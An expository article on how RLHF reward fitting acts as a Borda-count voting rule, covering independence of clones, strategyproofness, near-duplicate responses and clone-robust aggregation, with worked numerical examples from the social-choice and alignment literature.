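# Clone-Robustness and Strategyproofness in Aggregating Human Feedback for AI Training

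## How human comparisons become a reward function, and which voting rule this amounts to

Clone-robustness and strategyproofness are properties that a method for combining many people's judgments may have. Both come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, such as election results. They matter for AI because developers train chatbots partly on human comparisons. People say which of two answers is better, and the training procedure turns many such choices into a single standard of good behaviour. Because people disagree about what a good answer is, the procedure has to settle their disagreements, and so it acts as a voting rule.

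A procedure is clone-robust if its result changes little or not at all when someone adds near-copies of a response to the set being compared, whether by accident or to manipulate the result. A procedure is strategyproof if no participant can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text but may still produce repetitive or harmful output. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version in three steps.

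1. The model writes responses to a prompt. A rater, usually a person and sometimes another AI model, sees two of them and picks the one they prefer. Some developers ask raters to rank or score larger groups.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score, so that the scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For language models this function is typically itself a neural network, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen.
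3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. The literature calls the model at this stage the policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each response, given a prompt.

Developers add a penalty in the last step to keep the policy from drifting too far from the model they started with. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when nothing else limits the policy, the new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times exp(β r(y)), where r(y) is its reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. Small differences in reward can therefore change the probabilities a great deal. A reward gap of 0.15 between two responses multiplies their relative probability by about 1.16 when β is 1, and by about 4.5 when β is 10.

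Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the same statistical assumptions, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats it as equivalent to RLHF in its analysis.

### Fitting the rewards

The second step needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers response x to response y with probability

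P(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

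Given a set of comparisons, the developers look for the rewards under which the observed choices would have been most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. It does not always have an answer: if one response won every comparison, the likelihood would keep growing as its reward went to infinity. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) gives the general condition, which is that the network of comparisons must be strongly connected, so that a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. Theoretical work on RLHF avoids the difficulty with a small penalty on large rewards, known as regularisation. Write p(x ≻ y) for the share of comparisons between x and y that x won, and suppose that every pair came up equally often. The regularised fit then minimises

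− Σ p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, the second over all responses, and λ is a small positive number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this expression has exactly one minimum.

### Why the fit is a Borda count

In the Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival ranked below them. For pairwise comparisons, a response's Borda score is its average rate of winning against the other responses in the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that with unlimited data, and with a separate, freely adjustable reward for every response, the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly by Borda score.

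The proof takes a few lines. At the minimum, the derivative of the expression above with respect to each reward r(x) must be zero. Each rival y contributes σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x ≻ y) to that derivative, which is the win rate the model predicts minus the win rate the raters produced, and the penalty contributes λ r(x). So for every response x,

Σ p(x ≻ y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ r(x),

with both sums over the rivals of x. The left side is the Borda score of x times the number of rivals. Now add one half to each side, as if x had also met itself and tied. The right side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) = λt + Σ σ(t − r(z)) and the sum covers every response z in the set. This f is the same function for all responses, and it always increases with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

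Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with three responses, a, b and c. Raters prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 90% of the time. Leaving out the penalty and fixing the reward of c at zero, the conditions read

- for a: σ(r(a) − r(b)) + σ(r(a)) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- for b: σ(r(b) − r(a)) + σ(r(b)) = 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3
- for c: σ(−r(a)) + σ(−r(b)) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

and their solution is in the last column below.

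| Response | Win rate against a | Win rate against b | Win rate against c | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.25 | 0 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a population in which response a is worth 10 to three in five raters and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to nine in ten and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. Response a has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c), and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The fitted model still ranks b first, because nine in ten raters prefer b to c. The model reproduces each response's total wins but not the results of individual contests. It predicts that a beats b 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

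The mathematics is much older than RLHF. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in the late 1920s as a way to calculate tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Researchers still study Zermelo's iterative method for computing the fit, for example in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). According to Halpern and colleagues, the balance between predicted and observed win rates already appears in the work of Zermelo and of Bradley and Terry, but all three assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Anderson and co-authors stated the link to Borda voting in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues carried it over to RLHF, where that assumption about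 win rates generally fails because the comparisons come from many people.

Real training departs from the ideal case in several ways. One neural network scores all responses to all prompts, so changing one score moves others. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and co-authors showed that a reward restricted to a linear function of fixed features can rank one response above another that every rater prefers, which no Borda count would do. Many developers also replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, adds that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and concludes that the Borda reading is a useful intuition that may not hold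 exactly in deployed systems.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives some support to this intuition. They trained a scoring function on simulated comparisons between numbers from 0 to 1. A number below 0.8 was worth its own value, and a number from 0.8 up was worth either twice its value or nothing, with equal chances. Average worth keeps rising past 0.8 while the Borda score drops, and the learned scores followed the Borda score. The setting is very simple, so the result doesn't show how a commercial reward model behaves.

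### One rater and many

None of this matters much when a single rater with stable tastes supplies all the comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that if one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit converges to that person's true rewards as the comparisons of each pair accumulate. If the comparisons link all the responses, it makes no difference in the long run which pairs come up most often, because each pair's win rate fixes the difference between their rewards, and these differences add up consistently along any chain of pairs. The Borda ranking then matches the true one, because a response with a higher reward does better against every opponent.

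Pooling several raters can break this consistency. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters is not in general a Bradley–Terry rater, and gives an example with two equally common types of people and three responses.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
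| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

With the two types combined, the second response beats the first 50.2% to 49.8%. But the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats it only 52.0% of the time. The direct comparison therefore slightly favors the second response, while the comparison through the third clearly favors the first. No single set of rewards can reproduce all of these win rates, so the fitted rewards can only approximate them, and the result depends on how often each pair was compared. Shirali and colleagues find that raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4%, with the other two splitting the rest equally, is enough to move the first response from second place to first. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, and the third response ranks last in both. More data would not help, because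 the example already assumes an unlimited amount. Shirali and colleagues work through the example for DPO and point out that the same reasoning applies to RLHF.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for the four possible answers among Republicans, Democrats and others, then computed Borda scores under two slightly different mixes of answers. The top answer differed between the two mixes. They selected this question, and the rewards are estimates from a model of choice, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

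Raters' instructions can also cause disagreement. In another experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some labels marked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. Almost any way of pooling the labels would give a result between the first two, so the experiment is better evidence about pooling in general than about Borda in particular.

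Gölz and colleagues describe the result of a pooled fit as the utility function of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices and who need not resemble any actual rater. Pooled comparisons do not contain enough information to ensure that this user holds the raters' average opinion. Suppose half the raters value response b at 3, the other half value it at −1, and everyone values a at 0. If each rater picks the response they value more, the comparisons split evenly, as they would if the two halves valued b at 1 and −3. The average value of b is higher than that of a in the first case and lower in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that no algorithm working from such comparisons alone can always rank responses by average value. Procaccia and colleagues similarly prove that, for two raters who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, any algorithm's error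 in estimating their average rewards can be arbitrarily large.

### Judging the rule by axioms

If the data do not single out a correct answer, the choice of rule needs some other justification. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three candidates, and the winner depends on the rule. From the same ballots, the Borda count elects C, instant-runoff voting (which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts) elects A, and ranked pairs elects B.

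Social choice theorists compare such rules by the axioms they satisfy. An axiom is a requirement that a rule must meet for every possible set of votes. Unanimity, for example, requires the rule to rank x above y if every voter prefers x to y. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more demanding, and requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on how voters compare those two. The Borda count fails it, as the third response in Shirali and colleagues' example shows. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, for three or more candidates, the only rules that meet both requirements and turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. Any acceptable rule must therefore let other candidates affect how x and y are ranked to some degree, and the practical task is to decide which kinds of influence to exclude.

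In a 2024 position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues proposed that AI developers adopt this approach. Among other things, they suggest making the hidden vote explicit by having several raters rank the same responses, then combining the rankings with a voting rule chosen for its properties before fitting a reward model. They do not ask for every standard axiom. They observe that protection against anyone gaining by voting under several names matters for voting over the internet but is pointless in a meeting where people raise their hands. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, are more reserved about the classical theory because many attractive axioms conflict and its guarantees concern the worst case, whatever real data look like. They would still keep the axioms as a language for specifying what a training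 objective should do and for auditing what it has done.

Conitzer and colleagues consider strategic voting and independence of clones relevant to chatbots. The Borda count is open to strategic voting, and they note that it "badly violates" independence of clones. Independence of clones is much weaker than Arrow's condition, since it excludes only the influence of candidates that are virtually copies of one another. Conitzer and colleagues expect such copies to be common among chatbot responses.

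## Independence of clones in voting

Tideman (1987) introduced the axiom in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with a story from his childhood. When he was 12, he and a girl named Michelle were candidates for class treasurer. After a quick calculation, he also nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11, so he became treasurer.

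Tideman defines clones purely by how voters rank them. A set of clones is a group of two or more candidates, but not all the candidates in the election, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members of the group or level with any of them. Voters may disagree about which clone is best, as long as each of them keeps the clones together. A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever clones are on the ballot:

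1. If one of the clones wins, then one of the remaining clones must still win after any of them leaves the ballot. If none of the clones wins, such a departure must not make one of them win.
2. A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate also wins after any one of the clones leaves the ballot.

Removing a clone may therefore change which clone wins, but it can't move the victory into or out of the group.

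Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justify independence of clones by picturing candidates as points in a space of attributes. If all voters see two candidates at the same point, nobody has a reason to rank a third between them. A good rule should choose among the points without regard to how many candidates are at each. Zavist and Tideman admit that being adjacent on every ballot doesn't prove two candidates are alike, since different candidates can also be adjacent if no voter has the tastes that would separate them.

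Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives is far stronger than independence of clones. In elections with one winner, it requires that removing any loser leaves the result unchanged, which Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, calls independence of losers. Suppose that one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. If a wins and b then withdraws, c beats a by two votes to one. By symmetry, the same problem arises if b or c wins. Any rule that picks a single winner in this election, and follows the majority when two candidates remain, therefore violates independence of losers. Independence of clones imposes nothing here because no two candidates are clones, since for every pair some voter ranks the third candidate between them.

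### Two elections with a copy

Suppose 60 voters favor candidate a and 40 favor candidate b. Under plurality, where each voter names one candidate, a wins. Now suppose a copy of a joins the ballot and the 60 voters divide evenly, 30 for each version. Candidate b wins with 40 votes, because vote splitting harms the candidate who has a copy.

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, give the 1934 election for governor of Oregon as a real case. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary and ran as an independent. He received 95,519 votes, and the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne, received 86,923. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677, or 39% of the three candidates' combined votes.

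The Borda count, which is also the rule inside reward fitting, has the opposite weakness. With two candidates, a gets 60 points and b gets 40. Add a copy b' that every voter places just below b:

| Ballots | Points for a | Points for b | Points for b' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters: a, b, b' | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 voters: b, b', a | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Candidate b now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b. The 40 voters in the minority rank the copy between b and a, so each of their ballots now gives b two points more than a, while each of the other 60 still gives a only one point more than b. Voting theorists call this teaming, because a group of similar candidates helps one of its members win.

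If every voter ranks Q clones of b directly below b, each of b's supporters puts b ahead of a by Q + 1 points, while every other voter puts a ahead by one point. If P of N voters prefer b, then b overtakes a once P(Q + 1) exceeds N − P. With 99 clones, a single supporter among 100 voters is enough. Berker and colleagues prove that enough clones can reverse any two-candidate Borda result unless the vote is unanimous.

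The effect depends on voters agreeing that b is better than b'. If they ordered the two by coin toss, b and b' would average 90 points each, and a would still win with 120.

### Rules that pass

Of the 13 existing rules Tideman examined, only instant-runoff voting (which he calls the alternative vote) and Schwartz's GOCHA rule were independent of clones. GOCHA declares a tie whenever the leading candidates beat one another in a cycle. The Copeland rule failed this test, so replacing raters' split votes with the majority's verdict before fitting a reward model does not remove the dependence on clones. In Tideman's 48-voter example, Copeland elects one candidate outright, but deleting a clone of a losing candidate leaves the winner tied with another candidate.

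Instant runoff shows most plainly why a copy cannot matter. In the plurality example, the two versions of a have 30 first places each and b has 40. Whichever version goes out first, its 30 votes pass to the other, which then beats b by 60 to 40. The same reasoning covers any set of clones:

- When a clone goes out while others remain, the next surviving name on each of its ballots is another clone, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. The group keeps all its votes.
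- When an outsider goes out, each of its ballots passes either to the group or to another outsider. The number of clones left in the group makes no difference to which.
- An outsider with fewer votes than every single clone also has fewer than the group as a whole, so it would have gone out even if only one clone had stood.

By the time one clone is left, every remaining candidate has the votes they would have had if the other clones had never stood.

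Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved in 2014 that, among rules that repeatedly score the candidates and eliminate the lowest, only the single transferable vote satisfies an independence-of-clones property. With one seat to fill, that rule is instant runoff. It can reject a candidate who would beat every rival head to head, and a candidate can lose by moving up on someone's ballot. Tideman designed ranked pairs to avoid both faults while remaining independent of clones. Ranked pairs and the later Schulze method both work from head-to-head majorities and rely on all clones having the same margin against any given outsider.

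| Rule | How it finds the winner | What happens with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts until one is left | Follow every way of breaking the ties, then let a randomly drawn voter's ranking decide among the possible winners |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin down, skipping any that would complete a cycle; the top of the resulting ranking wins | Needs a special tie-break that uses one voter's ranking |
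| Schulze | Rates each chain of head-to-head results by its weakest link; the winner's best chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's best chain back | Needs an exception for candidates between whom every voter is indifferent |

Tideman proved that ranked pairs is independent of clones, assuming that no head-to-head contest is tied and that no two margins are equal except where clones make them equal. He conjectured that these assumptions were unnecessary. Zavist and Tideman refuted this two years later with an election of seven candidates and nine voters, in which one candidate can win only if a clone of a different candidate is on the ballot. They repaired the rule by using one voter's ranking to order the tied contests. *Split Cycle* (2020), which introduces another clone-independent rule, notes that the repaired version violates anonymity, the requirement to treat all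 voters alike.

The exception in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) arises when all voters are indifferent between two candidates, a and d. A fair rule must give them equal chances of winning. If two clones replace d, and voters are indifferent among all three candidates, a's chance has to fall, for instance from a half to a third.

Maximal lotteries, which choose the winner by a weighted random draw among the candidates, are also independent of clones. A cruder way to make any rule independent of clones is to find the clones, hold a preliminary contest within each set, and run the main election among the winners. Tideman considered this procedure and rejected it as incoherent. A single unusual ballot can separate two clones, and the procedure would then abruptly treat them as unrelated.

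### Cloning on purpose

*Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) studies a manipulator who can replace any candidate with several clones. Voters rank the clones together, in the original candidate's position. The manipulator can't control how voters order the clones, so the model has each voter order them at random. The manipulator succeeds if the preferred candidate, or one of its clones, wins or ties for first place.

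Under plurality, if at least one voter ranks the preferred candidate first, a manipulator can make success as likely as they wish, short of certainty, by cloning the stronger rivals until their supporters' votes are split among the clones. Under veto, where the candidate with the fewest last places wins, a manipulator can guarantee success by adding enough clones of their own candidate.

Borda is harder to exploit reliably. Unless every voter ranks the same rival above the manipulator's preferred candidate, cloning can make that candidate win under some ordering of the clones. But if the manipulator clones only the preferred candidate, random orderings are close to the worst case, because they spread the points evenly among the clones. Cloning a weaker candidate can work better. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank the candidates a, c, b, d and one ranks them d, c,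 b, a. Candidate a wins with 9 points to c's 8. Replacing b with three clones makes c win with 16 points to a's 15, however the voters order the clones.

Maximin, which scores each candidate by their worst head-to-head result, is vulnerable to manipulation by cloning only if the voters' orderings of the clones form an unusual cyclic pattern. In a million random trials with five voters and 20 clones, the pattern appeared once.

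It is difficult to recruit a convincing double of a political candidate. Elkind and colleagues think cloning is more practical when a party can nominate several people for one post, or when software agents vote on joint plans and can easily propose minor variations. Cloning also has an advantage over adding a genuinely new candidate, because the manipulator already knows roughly where voters will rank a clone.

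*Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences* (2011), by the same three researchers, characterizes which groups of clones can occur together and represents these families of groups as trees. The groups can overlap. If every voter ranks a, b and c consecutively in that order, then a and b are clones, and so are b and c, but a and c alone are not. Elkind and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that merges as few clones as possible until the remaining candidates fit on a single scale, such as from low to high taxes, where each voter's support falls in either direction from a favorite point.

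### Making the property easy to see

Independence of clones helps only if candidates trust it. Berker and colleagues observe that a candidate who doubts it may still withdraw for fear of splitting the vote or being blamed for a defeat. They therefore define a stronger property, obvious independence of clones, modelled on the economist Shengwu Li's work on auctions in which bidders can easily see that bidding honestly is their best strategy.

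A rule has the property if it can be run as a "clocked election", which removes one candidate per round until only the winner is left and treats all candidates alike. At any round, deleting the clones from the list of removed candidates must give a list that the count would also have produced without the clones. If the whole group of clones has been removed, the last one removed stays on the list to represent the group.

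A further condition rules out procedures that secretly compute the full result and then read out the losers from the bottom. Without it, every clone-independent rule with a final ranking would look obvious. Berker and colleagues imagine an observer who sees all the calculations so far but can add only a few simple steps. If this observer can already name a candidate who will be eliminated in a later round, the procedure does not count.

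Instant runoff passes because it works in rounds. Ranked pairs also passes, since a candidate is eliminated as soon as a defeat against them is accepted. The Schulze method fails because it has no natural order in which to compare the candidates. Under the procedures that pass, a clone can therefore withdraw halfway through the count without forcing a restart. The argument is purely mathematical, however, and Berker and colleagues did not test whether voters find ranked pairs more convincing than Schulze.

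### Should a rule ignore copies?

The number of similar candidates could be informative. According to Tideman, Borda reasoned that every candidate ranked below a given one should add equally to the estimate of its merit. In the worked example, all 100 voters prefer b to b'. This unanimous preference is some evidence about the quality of b if b' is an independent proposal, but only about the changed word if b' is b with one word changed. The rankings are identical in the two cases, and a clone-independent rule discards the evidence in both.

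Defenders of the axiom can answer that the ballots already compare a and b directly. Halpern and colleagues add that the number of variants of a chatbot's answer reflects how developers sample and filter responses as much as what people prefer. Procaccia and colleagues argue that a response very similar to an existing one adds little information about preferences.

These replies are weaker when the candidates come from the voters themselves. If 50 citizens independently submit nearly the same plan, the repetition is evidence of support. But plurality would hurt the plan by splitting its votes among the versions, and Borda might help it, so neither rule uses the evidence sensibly. Counting the submissions openly would be better.

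Real candidates are also rarely exact clones. Delemazure found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates, and he proves that the guarantee does not extend to near-clones. Suppose 50 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, another 50 rank them c, b, a, and one ranks them a, c, b. Only the last voter ranks c between a and b. If a wins and we treat a and b as clones, b should win when a is removed, but c beats b by 51 votes to 50. If b or c wins instead, the other should win when that winner is removed, because b and c are exact clones, but a beats each of them by 51 votes to 50. Adding equally many voters to the two large groups preserves these contradictions and makes a and b as close to exact clones as one likes. Therefore, no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can extend the guarantee to near-clones.

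Delemazure also considered a weaker condition, which requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all fail even this condition when there are four or more candidates.

His counterexamples rely on very close contests, and the same rules do much better on real ballots. He counted how often Tideman's conditions held when one of two near-clones left the race. Near-clones here are pairs of candidates that at least one voter, but no more than 20% of voters, ranked with another candidate between them.

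| Pairs of candidates | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-clones in Scottish elections | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Near-clones among group statements | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Exact clones among group statements | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The group statements come from an experiment in which a language model wrote four summaries of five people's opinions and the five then ranked them. Exact clones occurred in 36.5% of these 2,581 small elections, about twice the rate for random rankings. Borda mostly gave the right result even in these elections, but nobody was adding copies to win. The Scottish figures cover only voters who ranked every candidate.

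Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can guarantee more for near-clones. He suggests studying rules that choose partly by chance, and requiring only that removing a near-clone change each candidate's probability of winning by a limited amount. That limit would depend on how close the two near-clones were to being exact clones.

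## Near-duplicate responses in reward learning

Tideman defined clones by how voters rank them. That definition does not carry over to reward learning, where each rater compares a few pairs and nobody ranks the whole set. Procaccia and colleagues define clones by their content, describing each response with a list of numbers called its context. For text, the context can be an embedding, which a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two responses with the same context are exact clones. If their contexts are close but not identical, they are approximate clones, or near-duplicates, which might differ only by a synonym. Delemazure's near-clones, by contrast, need only be close on the ballots and may otherwise have little in common.

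Exact copies are easy to handle because a developer can find them automatically and pool their comparisons before fitting the rewards, as if they were one response. But a language model seldom repeats a long answer word for word. It tends to give the same few answers in many different wordings, with the points reordered or more detail added.

Merging works less well here because it needs a cutoff, and Procaccia and colleagues conclude that no such preprocessing can make standard reward fitting robust to near-duplicates. Suppose a developer groups responses that are closer than the cutoff and gives each group its members' average win rate. If a group contains two slightly different responses, adding another copy of the first pulls the average toward the first one's win rate. The size of that shift depends on how much the two original responses differ, so a more exact copy does not make it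 smaller.

### The definition

Procaccia and colleagues assume that raters' tastes change gradually with content, meaning that for some constant K, no rater's rewards for two responses differ by more than K times the distance between the responses' contexts. They call a dataset representative if, for every pair of responses, the share of comparisons between the two that each response won equals the probability that a randomly drawn rater would prefer it.

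An algorithm is then robust to approximate clones if, for every finite set M of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that the following holds. Take any new response x′ within ε of some response x in M. Let r be the rewards that the algorithm fits to representative data on M, and r′ the rewards it fits to representative data on M together with x′. Then

1. |r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, so the original and its near-duplicate get almost the same reward, and
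2. |r(z) − r′(z)| ≤ δ for every z in M, so no existing reward moves by more than the tolerance.

Tideman's axiom constrains only which candidate wins, but the second condition constrains the whole reward function, because the reinforcement-learning step uses every response's score. An algorithm could therefore keep the same response on top and still fail the second condition.

The restriction to representative data is needed because, when comparisons are scarce, the results for a near-duplicate are evidence about the original, and the rewards should change. With representative data, there is nothing left to learn about the original, so any change comes only from the copy's presence. Real datasets are far from representative. Developers often generate a new pair of responses for each comparison, so a given response may appear only once, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption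 may be unrealistic in such cases.

Halpern and colleagues, including Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, state the definition slightly differently in their 2026 survey. In the original definition, the permitted distance ε may depend on the set M as well as on δ, but in the survey a single ε must work for every finite set. This requirement is stronger, so an algorithm that meets the original definition may not meet the survey's.

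When responses are grouped by a distance cutoff, adding a paraphrase can merge responses that were previously separate. Suppose a developer groups responses that are at most 0.1 apart, and two responses are 0.101 apart. A paraphrase that is 0.002 from one and 0.099 from the other links all three into a single group. Requiring paraphrases to be less than 0.001 from the original would prevent this for this set. But other sets contain pairs that are 0.1001 or 0.10001 apart, so no permitted distance prevents it for every set.

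The difference matters most when many copies are added. Each addition creates a new set, so under the original definition the permitted distance may shrink each time. All 100 paraphrases in a batch may be close enough to the original response for the first addition but too far away for the second. Under the survey's definition, a developer who wants 100 additions to move no reward by more than δ in total can find the ε for δ/100 and use it for every addition. A larger batch may still need closer copies, and neither definition limits how much an unlimited number of paraphrases at a fixed distance can change the rewards.

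### Why standard fitting fails

In the earlier Borda example, candidate b overtook a because every voter ranked the copy directly below b. Near-duplicates can't have that effect here, because when raters' rewards for two responses are almost equal, each response wins about half of the comparisons between them. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting still fails their definition of clone-robustness, using three types of rater who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

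| Response | Type 1 (40% of raters) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 | 2.53 |
| b | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 | 2.30 |
| c | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 | 2.07 |

A type 1 rater prefers a to b with probability 100/110, a type 2 rater with probability 10/11 and a type 3 rater with probability 1/101. When these probabilities are weighted by group size, a beats b 64% of the time. The other win rates are calculated the same way. Each score below is the sum of a response's win rates, including a tie with itself.

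| Response | Win rate against a | Win rate against b | Win rate against c | Score | Score after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The fitted rewards follow the order of these scores, so a ranks highest until a second version of c is added to the set, after which b does. The first result is better because a has the highest average reward.

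Copying c helps b because c is b's easiest opponent and a's hardest. The copy gives every response one more contest against c. Response b gains 0.64 from it and a gains 0.45, and this difference of 0.19 exceeds a's original lead of 0.09, so b overtakes a. Response c stays in last place. Deliberate manipulation of this kind would be hard to spot because the response that benefits is not the one that was copied.

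If the penalty on large rewards is negligible, the copying changes the fitted rewards for a, b and c from 0.12, 0 and −0.12 to 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a against b by 3.3 before the copying, and the odds of b against a by 2.7 after it.

The proof uses an exact copy of c, which a developer could merge with the original, but a near-duplicate has the same effect. A change of t in a reward difference moves a win rate by at most t/4, so b still ranks ahead of a as long as no rater's rewards for c and its near-duplicate differ by more than about 0.19. With five versions of c in the set, a drops to last place. As the number of versions grows, the ranking depends almost entirely on how well each response does against c.

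Copying does harm only when some responses have more copies than others and raters disagree. If every response has the same number of copies, all scores grow in proportion. Uneven copying does no harm in the long run if a single Bradley–Terry rater supplies all the comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues treat the Borda score as the probability that a response beats an opponent drawn from the process that supplies the comparisons. Adding a paraphrase of c therefore has the same effect as drawing c more often, and that kind of shift changed the winner in Shirali and colleagues' example. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which majorities form a cycle among three responses. The fitted reward can put any of the three first, depending on which comparison is missing from the dataset.

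### Picking a favorite from a list

Some developers show raters three or more responses and ask only for the best one. The usual way to fit rewards to such choices extends the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the probability of choosing response y is e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^(r) over all the responses shown. The ratio between two responses' probabilities then does not depend on the other responses. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same name they give Arrow's condition on rules for combining preferences, although here it describes how people choose.

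*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows why near-duplicates lead to wrong predictions from choice models that assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. In its example, half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still choose "dog", and the cat lovers should divide between "cat" and "feline". But the model, fitted to the even split between "dog" and "cat", gives each of the three words a third.

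The same error can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and every list contains two responses of the first kind and one of the second. The two popular responses get 30% of the choices each and the other gets 40%, so the fit gives the less popular kind a reward higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. This is the same vote splitting that occurs in plurality elections.

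Xu and colleagues derive a general condition for a simplified model with two kinds of response, in which all responses of a kind are equally good. Suppose the lists contain k responses each, three or more, from a model that writes the majority's kind with probability ζ. As data accumulate, the trained model ends up producing only the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

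F = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

F is the average share of the majority's kind in lists that contain both kinds. If k were 2, F would be one half, and the answer most people prefer would win. With ζ = 0.8 and lists of four, F is 66%, so an answer that 60% of people prefer loses. Because the starting model already favors the popular answer, training on its responses makes the new model avoid that answer.

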